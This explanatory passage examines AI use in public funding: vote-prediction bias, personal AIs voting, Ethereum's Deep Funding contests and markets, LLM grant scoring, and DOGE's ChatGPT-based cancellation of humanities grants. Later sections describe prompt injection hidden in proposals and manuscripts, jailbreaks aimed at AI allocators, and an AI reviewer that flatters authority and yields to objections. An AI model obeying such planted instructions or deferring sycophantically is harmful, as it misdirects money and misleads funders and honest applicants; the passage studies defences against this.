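More recent models still make larger errors for some groups than for others. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Llama 3.1 to predict how nearly 11,000 Americans had voted in three presidential elections. The models were given each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. They were right about 85% of the time, but for some groups the predicted share of the vote was off by 10 percentage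 points or more. Accuracy was higher than in Brazil, but the task was probably easier, since ideology strongly predicts which of two American parties a person votes for.

### Why the right winners can come from the wrong ballots

*Generative AI voting* (2024) compared AI and human choices in several kinds of vote, including participatory budgeting. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, the two agreed more consistently on the collective result than on individual choices. This finding is useful to a city that only wants a forecast, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI system can represent people.

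A model can predict the totals of a vote exactly and still get most of the individual ballots wrong, because many different sets of ballots add up to the same totals. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a park and 40 want a library, and a model predicts those totals. It could have assigned the library to 40 of the park's supporters, and the park to the other 20 and to all 40 of the library's supporters. Only 20 of its 100 predicted ballots would then be correct.

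Individual ballots matter even to someone who cares only about which projects win, because under Equal Shares the same vote totals can produce different winners if the projects' supporters overlap differently.

Errors that cancel out across the whole town may not cancel out within a group. If a model gets 15 ballots wrong in a group of 100, with 13 errors favouring the park and 2 going against it, it overstates the group's support for the park by 11 percentage points. Opposite errors in another group may hide this in the town's total, even though the model misrepresents both groups.

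Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer does not solve the problem, because it removes random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. If the model gives the wrong answer for a particular voter 70% of the time, the majority of three attempts will be wrong 78% of the time, and the majority of 11 will be wrong 92% of the time.

Qi and colleagues tried other remedies. Telling the model to be fair could double the error for a group. Leaving education out of the profiles cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64%, which suggests that the model had relied too heavily on education. But leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups by over 40%. A city would therefore have to test each piece of information separately, and it could do so only by comparing predictions with the real votes of people in every group.

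### Personal AIs that vote for their owners

In a post on X on 21 February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed that people have personal AIs that vote for them. He called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian, but argued that AI used well could improve democratic and decentralised governance. He had already suggested AI as a remedy for decision fatigue in online communities, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*. César Hidalgo, who co-wrote the Brazilian study, had proposed a similar system in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy".

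Having a personal AI vote for each resident would address the overload that both Optimism's badgeholders and city voters have faced. The AI could read every proposal, including those from people with no school or club to campaign for them. It might also reduce the advantage of organised groups by voting for people who would otherwise not vote.

It is harder to tell whether the resulting ballot reflects what the owner wants. A personal AI could draw on years of its owner's messages and past votes, so it should do better than a model that knows only age and education. The Brazilian results partly support this, since training on people's own choices worked better than assuming they followed their party. But even at 77% accuracy, nearly one choice in four is wrong. An owner can correct these mistakes only by looking through the ballot, which uses up some of the time saved.

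Shared training adds a different risk, because if thousands of residents use versions of the same model, their ballots will share its biases, such as favouring projects near the top of a list. In a city like Elbląg, where the city-wide winner led by two votes, a bias that moved one ballot in a hundred to the same project would give it about 100 more votes. Human voters have biases too, but theirs are less likely to come from a single source that a software update can change overnight.

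A city could easily reduce some of this by showing each AI the projects in a different order, which would spread the effect of position evenly. Raising the temperature would also make the ballots less alike, but the extra variety would come from chance rather than from differences between the owners.

Shared models also give people who want to manipulate the vote a single target. Gudiño-Rosero studied prompt injection, which hides instructions to an AI system in ordinary text, using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. The attacks were designed to amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the group's consensus, and their success varied with the balance of opinion and the style of argument. In a budget vote, the obvious place to hide such instructions would be in the proposals, which every resident's AI has to read.

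Personal AIs could also encourage free-riding under Equal Shares, because an AI with a good forecast could identify popular projects likely to win without its owner's vote and leave them off the ballot. If many AIs left off the same project, it could lose even though most of their owners wanted it.

The closest test of the idea so far concerned policy discussions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026), AI agents deliberated on behalf of 746 people. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model, but most preferred taking part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. In separate tests, agents instructed to be more talkative or less cooperative had more influence. Giving each agent one vote instead would remove that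 advantage, but it would also remove the discussion, and Buterin himself warned that averaging opinions based on limited information does not produce well-informed decisions.

AI systems already vote in some blockchain communities. *Cybergov V0* describes a system that uses language models to vote in referendums on the Polkadot and Kusama networks, and argues that current AI can help with governance but shouldn't govern alone. Under Buterin's arrangement, by contrast, each person would have their own AI.

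A city that wanted to try personal AIs could first ask volunteers to fill in part of the ballot by hand, without seeing their AI's choices. It could then compare how often each AI agreed with its owner and with the owner's neighbours. If the AI agreed with the neighbours just as often, it would be voting as a typical resident would, and the owner would have gained little by having a personal one.

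## Deep Funding: AI models compete to predict a human jury

Deep Funding is a scheme for paying the developers of Ethereum's free software. AI models compete to predict the views of one small jury, not the views of an individual owner, as a personal AI has to. The most accurate predictions determine how the money is divided.

### From a map of software to a payment

The original design has five steps:

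1. The organisers draw a graph, a map of which software depends on which. Ethereum is at the top. Below it are core repositories (a repository holds the code of one project), such as go-ethereum, and below each of those are the libraries it uses.
2. Every link in the graph needs a weight, the share of credit that passes along it. The weights below any one item add up to 1.
3. Anyone can enter a model that fills in all the weights.
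4. Jurors who know the software compare a sample of pairs. They say which of the two is more valuable and how many times more.
5. The organisers score each model against the jurors' answers and divide the money by the weights of the best one.

Each core repository also has an originality score, the share of its money that it keeps. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers' account of the scheme, gives an example with a pool of $350,000. If go-ethereum has a weight of 10% and an originality score of 80%, it is allocated $35,000, keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. Optimism's formula for developer tools also passed credit along dependencies, but OSO chose its weights.

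Vitalik Buterin, who pledged more than $170,000 for the first trial, summed up the idea as AI being the engine and humans the steering wheel. One vote among thousands rarely changes a result, so voters have little reason to study the options. A panel might study them carefully, but no panel has time to judge thousands of libraries. Buterin proposes asking a few people for a small number of careful judgments and letting AI apply them to everything else. He prefers an open contest to a single official AI, which would concentrate power and give manipulators one target. In a contest, nobody has to trust a model in advance, because it gains influence only if its predictions match people's judgments.

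Deep Funding works only if the jurors agree enough for their answers to point in a common direction and reach those answers independently of the models they are testing.

### Scoring a model

Suppose a juror says that repository A is worth 4 times as much as B, and a model's weights make it worth 2 times as much. The error is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two ratios, squared:

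(ln 4 − ln 2)² = 0.693² ≈ 0.48

A model that valued A at 8 times as much as B would have the same error, because doubling and halving a ratio change its logarithm by the same amount. A model that valued B at twice as much as A would have an error of 4.32. The model's score is its average error over all the comparisons, so lower is better.

Squaring gives extreme answers a lot of influence. One juror rated Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum programs, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing them. If a model put that ratio at 10, this answer would add an error of 21, as much as 44 answers like the one above. Niemerg (2026), in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, reports that Solidity ended up with roughly 25% of all the funding after this answer was reconciled with the rest. The juror may not have intended that, since the app did not show how an answer would affect the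 funding.

A formula called Huber loss reduces the influence of extreme answers by squaring small errors but making the penalty for large ones grow only linearly. If the switch comes at a difference of 1, the extreme answer counts as much as 17 ordinary ones instead of 44. But the choice of formula also affects how much money each project gets. David Gasquez, a data scientist who has entered several of these contests, writes in notes titled *Deep Funding* that Huber loss gave 30% of the trial's weight to the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum, a share jurors did not find reasonable. Another entrant, duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, fitted weights to 374 comparisons by squared error and got 17% for the same repository. Part of the gap may come from using different comparisons.

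### The trial and the first full round

The trial ended in late 2025 and covered 45 repositories. A larger round followed as part of Gitcoin Grants 24.

| | Trial (2025) | Gitcoin round (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Core repositories | 45 | 98 |
| Jurors | About 45 | About 50, of whom about 20 finished every task |
| Judgments | About 650 | About 500 at the organisers' last count |
| Prizes for model builders | $30,000 | $20,000 |
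| Money for software | More than $170,000 pledged | $350,000 |
| What sets the weights | The winning model | Market prices |

Thirty models entered the trial, and the organisers used the winner's weights to divide money among the 45 repositories. For the 2026 round, they used the same model to pick the top 80 of 201 new candidates. People then removed inactive repositories and self-described applications, which left 53. Adding 44 repositories from the trial and the one that runs Deep Funding itself brought the total to 98.

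No juror had compared most of the new candidates, so the model's output almost entirely determined the outcome. The model had won by predicting opinions about 45 well-known repositories, which is weak evidence that it could evaluate 201 others. Grow the Pie, an analytics site, keeps its code in three repositories, and none of them ranked high enough to qualify. By contrast, teams in Optimism's fifth round had gained by splitting their work.

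### How far the jurors agreed

By the end of March 2025, exactly two jurors had compared each of 60 pairs of core repositories. They chose the same repository 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%. Jurors agreed much more often about libraries lower down the graph, on 89% of 28 pairs, probably because those lists mixed essential code with minor utilities. Jurors typically spent about three minutes on a pair of core repositories, and those who took longer gave much the same answers.

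These rates limit how accurately any model can predict a single juror's answers. If each juror gives the more common answer with probability q, and they decide independently, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². For that to equal 0.63, q must be about 0.75. Even a model that always picked the repository most jurors preferred would mispredict a given juror's answer about one time in four.

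The jurors' multipliers were even less reliable. According to Niemerg, the median multiplier was 5, but the median ratio between projects was only 1.8 in the set of weights that best fitted all the answers. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold. But jurors could produce the same gap without exaggerating if they disagreed about which project was worth more. For example, if two jurors say A is worth 5 times B and a third says B is worth 5 times A, averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of about 1.7.

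Even weights fitted directly to the jury's answers match them poorly, which is another sign of how noisy the answers are. duemelin's fit had an average squared error of 4.22, which corresponds to missing a juror's multiplier by a factor of nearly eight. A few extreme answers account for some of that error, but no set of weights can match jurors who contradict one another.

In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez examined 407 of the comparisons, made by 37 jurors. More than three-quarters of the pairs were compared by only one juror. No juror contradicted themselves about the order of projects, but their multipliers were often inconsistent. Gasquez also removed each juror in turn and recalculated the weights. Removing the most influential juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed the weights by 34% on average. Removing the next most influential changed them by 5%.

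In the discussion of *The Pairwise Paradigm*, Buterin argued that people care about some things much more than others but have trouble telling how strong their own preferences are. Daniel Kronovet, who has researched pairwise comparison since 2016, agreed that such differences are real but said they are hard to measure, and that administrators regain power because they must decide how to clean up noisy multipliers. The organisers considered asking only which project was better, but kept the multiplier because they feared a flat result like those in Optimism's early rounds.

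### A panel of nine language models

Gasquez gave nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude, Qwen and Mistral, the jurors' task of comparing pairs of the 45 repositories by their contribution to Ethereum. The models could search the web and look at GitHub. They made 612 comparisons, almost as many as the jury, and Gasquez turned these into weights with the same formula the contest used for the jury's comparisons.

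The panel held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jury's answers. When Gasquez added the human comparisons, the score did not improve. He also found that the simplest method, fitting weights to the published answers alone, would have placed in the top three.

A jury is still useful for checking language models, even if they can match it unaided. Without the jury, nobody would have known that the panel of models gave answers close to those of experts, and the panel could drift away from them when the projects or the models change. A small number of human judgments may be enough to check a model even when they are too few to train one. This role is more modest than steering the panel, since adding the jurors' answers did not improve the panel's own.

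### Getting experts to answer

For the 2026 round, Niemerg built Verdict, a new app for jurors. Buterin shared the announcement in December 2025, and many people visited, but after about three months roughly 20 had finished all the tasks. Most of the data came from people the programme's leader, Devansh Mehta, had messaged personally. Nearly all the judgments about libraries came from sessions in which Mehta sat with the maintainers or talked them through the app on a call.

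Jurors are unpaid, and each question takes two to 20 minutes. Niemerg concludes that motivation matters more than the app's design, and proposes that a repository receive money only after someone from its team has served as a juror. This rule would bring in well-informed jurors, but they would all be competing for the same pool of money and could gain by marking down rivals.

A committee of three decides which judgments count. Its members are Mehta and two people from the Dev Tools Guild, whose own repositories were among those in the trial. They look for answers with strong reasons. Two of the three must agree to add a new member. The organisers acknowledge that the committee holds significant power and call it a stopgap.

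### When AI helps the people who are checking it

Verdict shows jurors a short AI-written summary of each repository. Jurors praised this feature more than any other, and it let them judge projects they knew only by name. The app also shows an AI suggestion beside each comparison, with a winner, a multiplier and an explanation.

The suggestions and the summaries were both based on the same ranking. Niemerg converted a set of weights that Gasquez had made, apparently from another panel of language models, into an answer for every pair. The AI that wrote the suggestions was instructed to disagree with those answers less than 10% of the time. The AI that wrote the summaries was given each repository's rank and adjusted its language to match, so even a juror who ignored the suggestions would read a description that reflected the ranking.

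Niemerg meant the suggestions as a starting point that jurors could reject. But if jurors lean towards them, the human answers will look more like the AI ranking, and any model that resembles that ranking will score well, whether or not it is right. The suggestions are based on weights from Gasquez, who also enters the contests. Niemerg does not report how jurors answered without the suggestions, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hiding the suggestions from a random half of jurors would measure it.

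The problem is greater for libraries, because the jurors start from the AI's answers. An AI agent searched the code of all 98 repositories to see how each one used its libraries, and a language model then compared the libraries in pairs. Verdict fills in the resulting weights, and maintainers change the ones they disagree with, usually four to seven on a list of up to 70. Several maintainers said the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important libraries in nearly every case, but they had already seen its list.

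The maintainers did not approve every prefilled weight. One raised a library's weight because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about. The earlier method, which asked people to compare long lists of mostly irrelevant libraries, had largely failed. Prefilling the weights made the task possible, but it also made the maintainers' answers much less useful as an independent check.

### Fitting the leaderboard

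Public leaderboards let entrants learn about the hidden answers by submitting many guesses and keeping whatever improves the score. In the trial, a team from Bhutan joined with five hours left, fitted weights to all the published comparisons and immediately took first place. The team knew that the leaderboard was scoring it on the same data it had fitted. kwachunling reached the provisional top ten with a neural network, then scored nothing on the hidden comparisons used for the final ranking. Omniacs.DAO, however, describes in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* how it finished sixth despite the hidden data, after giving up on ordinary modelling and deliberately fitting the public leaderboard.

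This requires little knowledge, as one entry in the 2026 contest for core repositories shows. Collinsaondongu, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, rated the 98 repositories by hand and then adjusted a single number that controlled how unequal the weights were. Each step towards inequality improved the entry's score, until Solidity had about 37% of the total weight. Omniacs.DAO, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, asked ChatGPT and Grok for advice that year, and both recommended using the leaderboard as feedback in a search for higher scores.

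The contest for libraries was the easiest to exploit. Entrants had to fill in 3,677 weights for 83 repositories, but the public leaderboard scored only three repositories, with 162 weights between them. Anas reported in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that changing weights in the other 80 left the score unchanged. Just before the original deadline, the organisers extended the contest and published the jury's weights for the three scored repositories. James, who had led for several days with a score of 0.164, pointed out that anybody could now get a perfect score.

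In this contest, the score was the total difference between a model's weights and the jury's, averaged over the three repositories. Half the score is the share of a repository's money that the model would send to the wrong place. Ash made more than 50 submissions by adjusting earlier ones but could not get below 0.27, which means misdirecting about 14% of the money. A more principled model, which counted how many files used each library and combined hundreds of answers from language models, scored worse, at 0.36.

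Ash then studied the published answers and wrote prompts explaining why certain libraries mattered. In one prompt, Ash told Claude that three libraries deserved about 20% each, the share the jury had given them. The score fell to 0.075, but that mostly shows that Claude can follow a description of the answer.

Another entrant trained a model on the published weights and reached 0.0175. The same write-up also reports the method's errors when predicting one of the three repositories from the other two. On the leaderboard's scale, those errors come to about 0.63, so nearly a third of the money would have gone to the wrong libraries. By Anas's figures, the weights that Verdict had filled in for the jurors score about 0.35 without further modelling, which is better than the trained model did on repositories it had not seen.

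That model's best predictors were also various forms of the prefilled weights, which accounted for more than three-quarters of its reliance on data. One AI had proposed the weights, maintainers had corrected a few, and other AIs were predicting the result mainly from the first AI's proposal. The final ranking was to depend partly on judgments the entrants had not seen. More hidden repositories would make it much harder to win by overfitting.

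### Replacing the contest with a market

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta proposed replacing the contest with a prediction market. Each repository has a token that pays out according to the weight the jury eventually gives the repository. Until then, the token's price serves as the repository's weight. A trader who thinks a repository is underrated buys its token, which raises the price.

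In a contest with fixed prizes, an entrant can submit several models under different names and collect a prize for whichever does best. In the market, every prediction costs money, so using many names brings no advantage. Traders can also limit their bets to software they know instead of filling in thousands of weights, and prices can keep moving as projects change. Jurors need to check only some of the links, and because traders do not know which ones, they have a reason to price all of them carefully.

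Yeung and colleagues also hope that the market will be more accurate than the jury. If a repository's true weight is w and the jurors' bias is b, its token pays w + b on average. Traders who can't predict b do best by trading towards w. Keeping the jurors' names secret hides individual quirks, but traders can still use the hundreds of published comparisons to learn the biases that most jurors share. If a repository deserves 3% and traders expect the jury to give it 1%, they can make money by selling its token until the price falls to 1%.

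The trial market resolved on the same jury data as the contest, and traders staked more than $10,000. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 so that traders always had someone to trade with, and got $38,000 back. They regard the $6,000 loss as the price of the information, assuming that the market's final prices were closer to the jury's judgments than its starting prices were.

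The organisers of the 2026 round argue that manipulation is self-correcting because other traders can profit by betting against it. Suppose a project buys tokens until its originality score reaches 100%, which would let it keep all its money, and the jury later decides on 80%. Its tokens then pay 80 cents on the dollar, and whoever bet against it takes the difference. But the project may gain more in funding than it loses on the bet. One percentage point of weight in a $350,000 round is worth $3,500, while trades totalled only $1,500 at the organisers' last count. A project that lost a $1,000 stake but gained one point would come out $2,500 ahead, unless other traders or the jury corrected the price before the payout.

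In his notes, Gasquez warns that projects may do this at the last minute, when nobody has time to respond. He adds that trading early can matter more than having a good model, which may put off the best modellers. The organisers have also found that the amount of money they put in affects the result, because prices hardly move if there is too much and swing wildly if there is too little. In the original proposal, jurors could examine a suspicious price and overrule it, but this depends on the same small supply of willing experts.

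### Forecasting Gitcoin's 23rd round

In a related contest in spring 2025, data scientists built models to forecast how the Gitcoin Grants 23 funding round would divide $1.5 million (Mehta 2026, *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*). They had 36 hours, between the close of applications and the first donations. Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation put up $10,000 in prizes, and contestants submitted 11 models.

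The best model, again by Gasquez, had a root mean squared error of 0.016. The weakest scored 0.034, and random guesses would have scored about 0.04. Random guessing is easy to beat, so a more useful baseline would be to assume that every project gets the same share as last time.

According to the forum version of *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the useful signals included the number of contributors, the amount each had given in past rounds and online enthusiasm for the project. One entrant in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge* combined past funding patterns with Gitcoin's matching formula. All of these help predict which projects will get money, but none measures whether a project is useful. If well-known projects received too much in the past, an accurate model will give them too much again.

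Mehta suggests that a funder could use the winning model to run "shadow rounds", which estimate what a project would have received had it taken part, or to allocate the money if fake accounts have overrun the real vote. But any fake accounts in earlier rounds would have affected the model's training data. A new project with no donors would also start with a low forecast and have little chance to prove it wrong.

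It is safer to use forecasts to flag unexpected results. If a project does far better than forecast, the organisers can look for fake donors or favouritism, though a good newcomer will also exceed its forecast. Mehta hoped that a model might even correct the vote by giving less to a popular but ineffective repository. However, training a model to predict the vote does not reward it for making such corrections.

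Mehta admits that funders choosing among several lists might pick the one that favours their friends. A reader of the retrospective saw no demand for simulated rounds and thought the real test was whether anyone would pay for one.

### What a match with 45 experts means

A model could agree with the jury because both can identify valuable software, or because both rely on the same reputations. Language models learn those reputations from the articles and discussions that experts read. Gasquez's panel cannot distinguish between these explanations, because famous Ethereum software is often important too.

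Cases where the jury disagrees with a library's reputation are more informative. According to Ash, language models rated immer, a small library for managing data, as easy to replace. The jury gave it 11% of the credit for hardhat, a widely used developer tool that relies on immer throughout. Another library, go-bip39, looked important, but the program that uses it needs it only once, during setup, and the jury gave it 0.02%. A model that got such cases right without seeing the jury's answers would have learned something about how the software works.

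Other disagreements are about values. In a later part of *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas tested whether the jury favoured core repositories that many others depend on, and found a slightly negative correlation of −0.13. The jurors gave high weights to written specifications and to programs for running Ethereum, although hardly any other code depends on these. Someone who thinks funding should go to little-noticed code that many projects depend on could accept every fact the jurors relied on and still want to divide the money differently. Ash thought that jurors marked down a cryptography library because it has commercial backing. If so, a model that copies them has learned a rule about financial need that nobody had agreed on.

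The experts who judged the trial's write-ups disagreed about what the models were for. One criticised an entrant for trying to do better than the jurors instead of imitating them. Another said an entry by Niemerg, which gave a language model a separate persona for each juror, was "gaming the system", because the aim was to work out what repositories were worth.

The models are scored on how well they imitate the jurors, and a funder can test how well they do this. It could recruit new jurors, show them no AI suggestions and have two of them judge every pair. If the model agreed with each juror about as often as the jurors agreed with one another, it could reasonably stand in for one more juror from the same group. A funder that wanted the views of teachers, users or maintainers of obscure libraries would have to put them on the jury.

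## Language models that judge applications directly

Deep Funding's models compete to predict how a human jury would compare projects. A funder can also give a language model one application at a time and ask for a score or label that affects who gets paid. Research funders have a strong reason to try this because their applications are long and complex, and the academics who could assess them are often reluctant to.

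### How closely models agree with reviewers

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The team compared the models' scores with those of the original reviewers and of the panel members who assessed the shortlisted applications. The funder kept the applications on a secure system without internet access, so the team used only models small enough to run there. The best results came from averaging ten scores per application from Google's Gemma 3 27B.

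The team measured agreement by rank correlation. As with Kendall's tau, 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

| Who is compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| Gemma and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |
| Gemma and one panel member | 0.14 |

Reviewers agreed with each other so little that Gemma agreed with them almost as much. The correlation of 0.24 between reviewers means, very roughly, that two reviewers would put 58% of pairs of applications in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemma and a reviewer, the figure is about 56%.

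A simple model of what this could mean for a funder treats each reviewer's score as a view that all reviewers share plus random error. A single reviewer's score then has a correlation of √0.24, or 0.49, with the shared view, and Gemma's has a correlation of 0.19/0.49, or 0.39. The average of three reviewers' scores has a correlation of 0.70. Replacing one reviewer with Gemma lowers this only to 0.66, while dropping that reviewer without a replacement lowers it to 0.62. The calculation assumes that Gemma's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, and it treats the shared view as correct, including any shared prejudice.

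Gemma did much worse against the panel. This may be partly because panel members, unlike Gemma, saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would make them agree more with one another. Gemma also saw only the sections on the project's vision and approach, not those on the team, budget or ethics. Thelwall and colleagues still considered the correlations too weak for AI to replace experts at the final stage. They suggested using it to find the weakest applications, stand in for one reviewer or check human scores for bias.

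The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than Gemma 3 27B, so a funder that could use them might get better results. But disagreement among reviewers limits how closely any model can match their judgments, as it did with Deep Funding's jury. In the simple model above, even an AI system that reproduced the reviewers' shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.49 with a single reviewer.

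The gap between AI and people was larger for an older set of applications. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. When Gemma was given only titles and summaries, its correlation with the experts was 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between reviewers. With the full text, its correlation fell to 0.24, though the drop could be due to chance because there were so few applications.

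The Swedish records also show why a model's agreement with reviewers doesn't prove that its judgments are good. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used them to show that the reviewers had favoured men and applicants with ties to committee members. A model that agreed perfectly with those reviewers would have favoured the same people.

### Repeated scores, famous names and long answers

A language model can give the same application a 4 four times and a 5 the fifth time, so a funder that asks only once gets a result that depends partly on chance. The average of the five scores, 4.2, is more informative than any one of them because it suggests that the application is slightly better than a typical 4.

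Models also tend to score more generously than people and to use less of the scale. In the largest of the four British funding calls, reviewers' scores had a mean of 4.09 out of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Gemma's averaged scores had a mean of 4.86 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a pass mark of 4.5 would reject about 69% of applications using the reviewers' scores and 7% using Gemma's. Funders can avoid this problem by using the model's ranking or by rescaling its scores.

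Biases are harder to correct. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer of research papers favoured authors with authority, favoured longer text, and backed down too easily when authors objected to a criticism. The experiment used only one reviewing model and a limited set of tests, so other models may behave differently.

A funder can test its own system for such biases by changing one thing about an application, such as the applicant's university, and scoring both versions. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies this kind of test to grant proposals. Removing names before the model reads an application should also help, although the model may still recognise a well-known researcher from the work described.

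### The case for one reader with the same criteria

Human reviewers have biases too, and applicants can't choose who reads their work. Thelwall and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers are harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so an application has an advantage if it happens not to reach a specialist. A model can read every application in full and apply the same criteria to each. Optimism's badgeholders found that a group of people can't do this when there are hundreds of applications.

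Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* makes a similar argument for using AI in the first round of selection. It attributes inconsistent screening to the scale of the task, not to the people who do it. When Stanford Impact Labs tested AI for shortlisting, it told applicants about the AI, let them opt out and kept people involved in the review.

Some funders choose partly by lottery among applications that pass a quality threshold, because they doubt anyone can rank them reliably. If the experts' scores contain any useful information, a model that agrees with them even weakly should do better than a lottery. But a lottery gives everyone who passes the threshold the same chance, and a rejected applicant may win next time. If the model marks down an unusual kind of project, it will probably do so every year and at every funder that uses it.

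### Screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona already uses AI to screen applications for biomedical research grants. It trained three algorithms on successful past applications to identify proposals with little chance of being funded. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the results of one round:

| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 714 |
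| Flagged by AI | 122 |
| Reinstated by two human reviewers | 46 |
| Rejected after screening | 76 |
| Sent to peer review | 638 |
| Funded | 34 |

The two reviewers overruled the AI on 38% of the flagged applications, so they were doing more than approving its suggestions. Their decisions also reduced the number of peer reviews that the screening saved, to about 11% of the total.

It is harder to tell whether the AI picked the right applications to reject. Only about one in 19 of those sent to peer review won money, so rejecting 76 at random would have eliminated only about four winners. The foundation could learn more by checking how many of the 46 reinstated applications were later funded. As with a city's machine-ranked shortlist, it could also test the AI's rejections by sending a random few to peer review, without telling the reviewers which ones.

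*Results of the Call* (2026), from the "la Caixa" Foundation, reports that 32 of 800 proposals shared €25.7 million in the 2026 call. The foundation publishes breakdowns by subject and region, which outsiders can use to look for uneven results. Under its 2026 guidelines for health research, applicants cannot appeal if the foundation dismisses their proposals at the eligibility stage, before peer review.

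### Instructions hidden in applications

Applicants can try to persuade an AI reviewer as they would a human one, but they can also try to influence it by putting instructions in the application. The model receives the funder's instructions and the applicant's text together and may confuse the two.

Eito Miyamura, a co-founder of EdisonWatch, showed that commands hidden in a calendar invitation might trick ChatGPT into revealing someone's private data. In September 2025, Vitalik Buterin responded by warning that this vulnerability makes simple forms of AI governance a bad idea. If an AI allocates funding, he wrote, people "WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can, according to The Daily Hodl (2025). A jailbreak is text designed to make a model ignore its rules. Buterin preferred competing models checked by a human jury, which is the idea behind Deep Funding.

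Researchers had already tried something similar. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) discusses research papers whose authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in the text. Readers would not notice the instructions, but a reviewer who pasted the paper into a language model would pass them on. The article cites a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions across different models, though this is not the chance of getting a paper accepted. In the article's test, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism, so the risk depends partly on how a reviewer uses the model.

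*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that attackers could raise scores more reliably by refining their instructions against a substitute reviewer before submitting the paper. This is easier when a funder uses a publicly available model, because applicants can test their instructions on the same one.

### What defences can catch

Funders can look for hidden text by comparing what is visible on a page with the text in the file. They can also use software to search for instructions. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested a defence that divides a paper into chunks, retrieves the suspicious ones and checks them. The defence worked consistently on attacks that a computer had optimised using either of two models. A language model was poor at spotting these attacks, even when the researchers had told it what kind to expect.

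False alarms also matter, because they amount to accusing an honest applicant of cheating. None of the three defences in the study raised a false alarm on 30 papers that discussed such attacks without containing any. This is a good result, since such papers are difficult to judge, but with only 30 examples the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

A filter for hidden text can't stop applicants from including visible text written to raise the model's score. In a follow-up quoted by AMBCrypto, Buterin compared this to a fraudster "wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy". An applicant could score many drafts with a similar model and keep the changes that raised the score, much as entrants in Deep Funding's contests learned from the leaderboard. Many honest applicants would probably do the same, and the funder would learn less from every application.

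Buterin favoured human jurors who use language models as aids. This would help if the jurors also read the applications themselves. A juror who reads only an AI-written summary could be misled by the same hidden instruction without seeing it.

### How ChatGPT labelled humanities grants

The best-documented case of a language model affecting public money is from April 2025, when the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants worth over $100 million. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created that year to cut spending, had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. Judge Colleen McMahon set out the evidence in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

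The agency normally consulted expert panels, its own staff and an advisory council before its head approved a grant. After President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the agency's staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI and a few other subjects. DOGE's Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities research.

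Fox used ChatGPT to recheck grants the agency's staff had marked as unrelated. He pasted in each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* also reports that, when lawyers questioned them, the DOGE employees acknowledged using ChatGPT.

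Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT linked a whaling museum to DEI because its new exhibition would be "inclusive", and an edition of Roman laws because it would contribute to understanding Roman history. It also linked DEI to projects to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany and study how the plastics industry influenced building codes.

Fox gave the model only the descriptions, although it could have read all of the applications. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. The process therefore gained speed from AI but not the main advantage claimed for it, which is a full and consistent reading of every case.

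### Who made the decision

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that gave each grant a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale". He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting head, who did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. A rationale beside every grant could easily give the impression that a person had considered each one.

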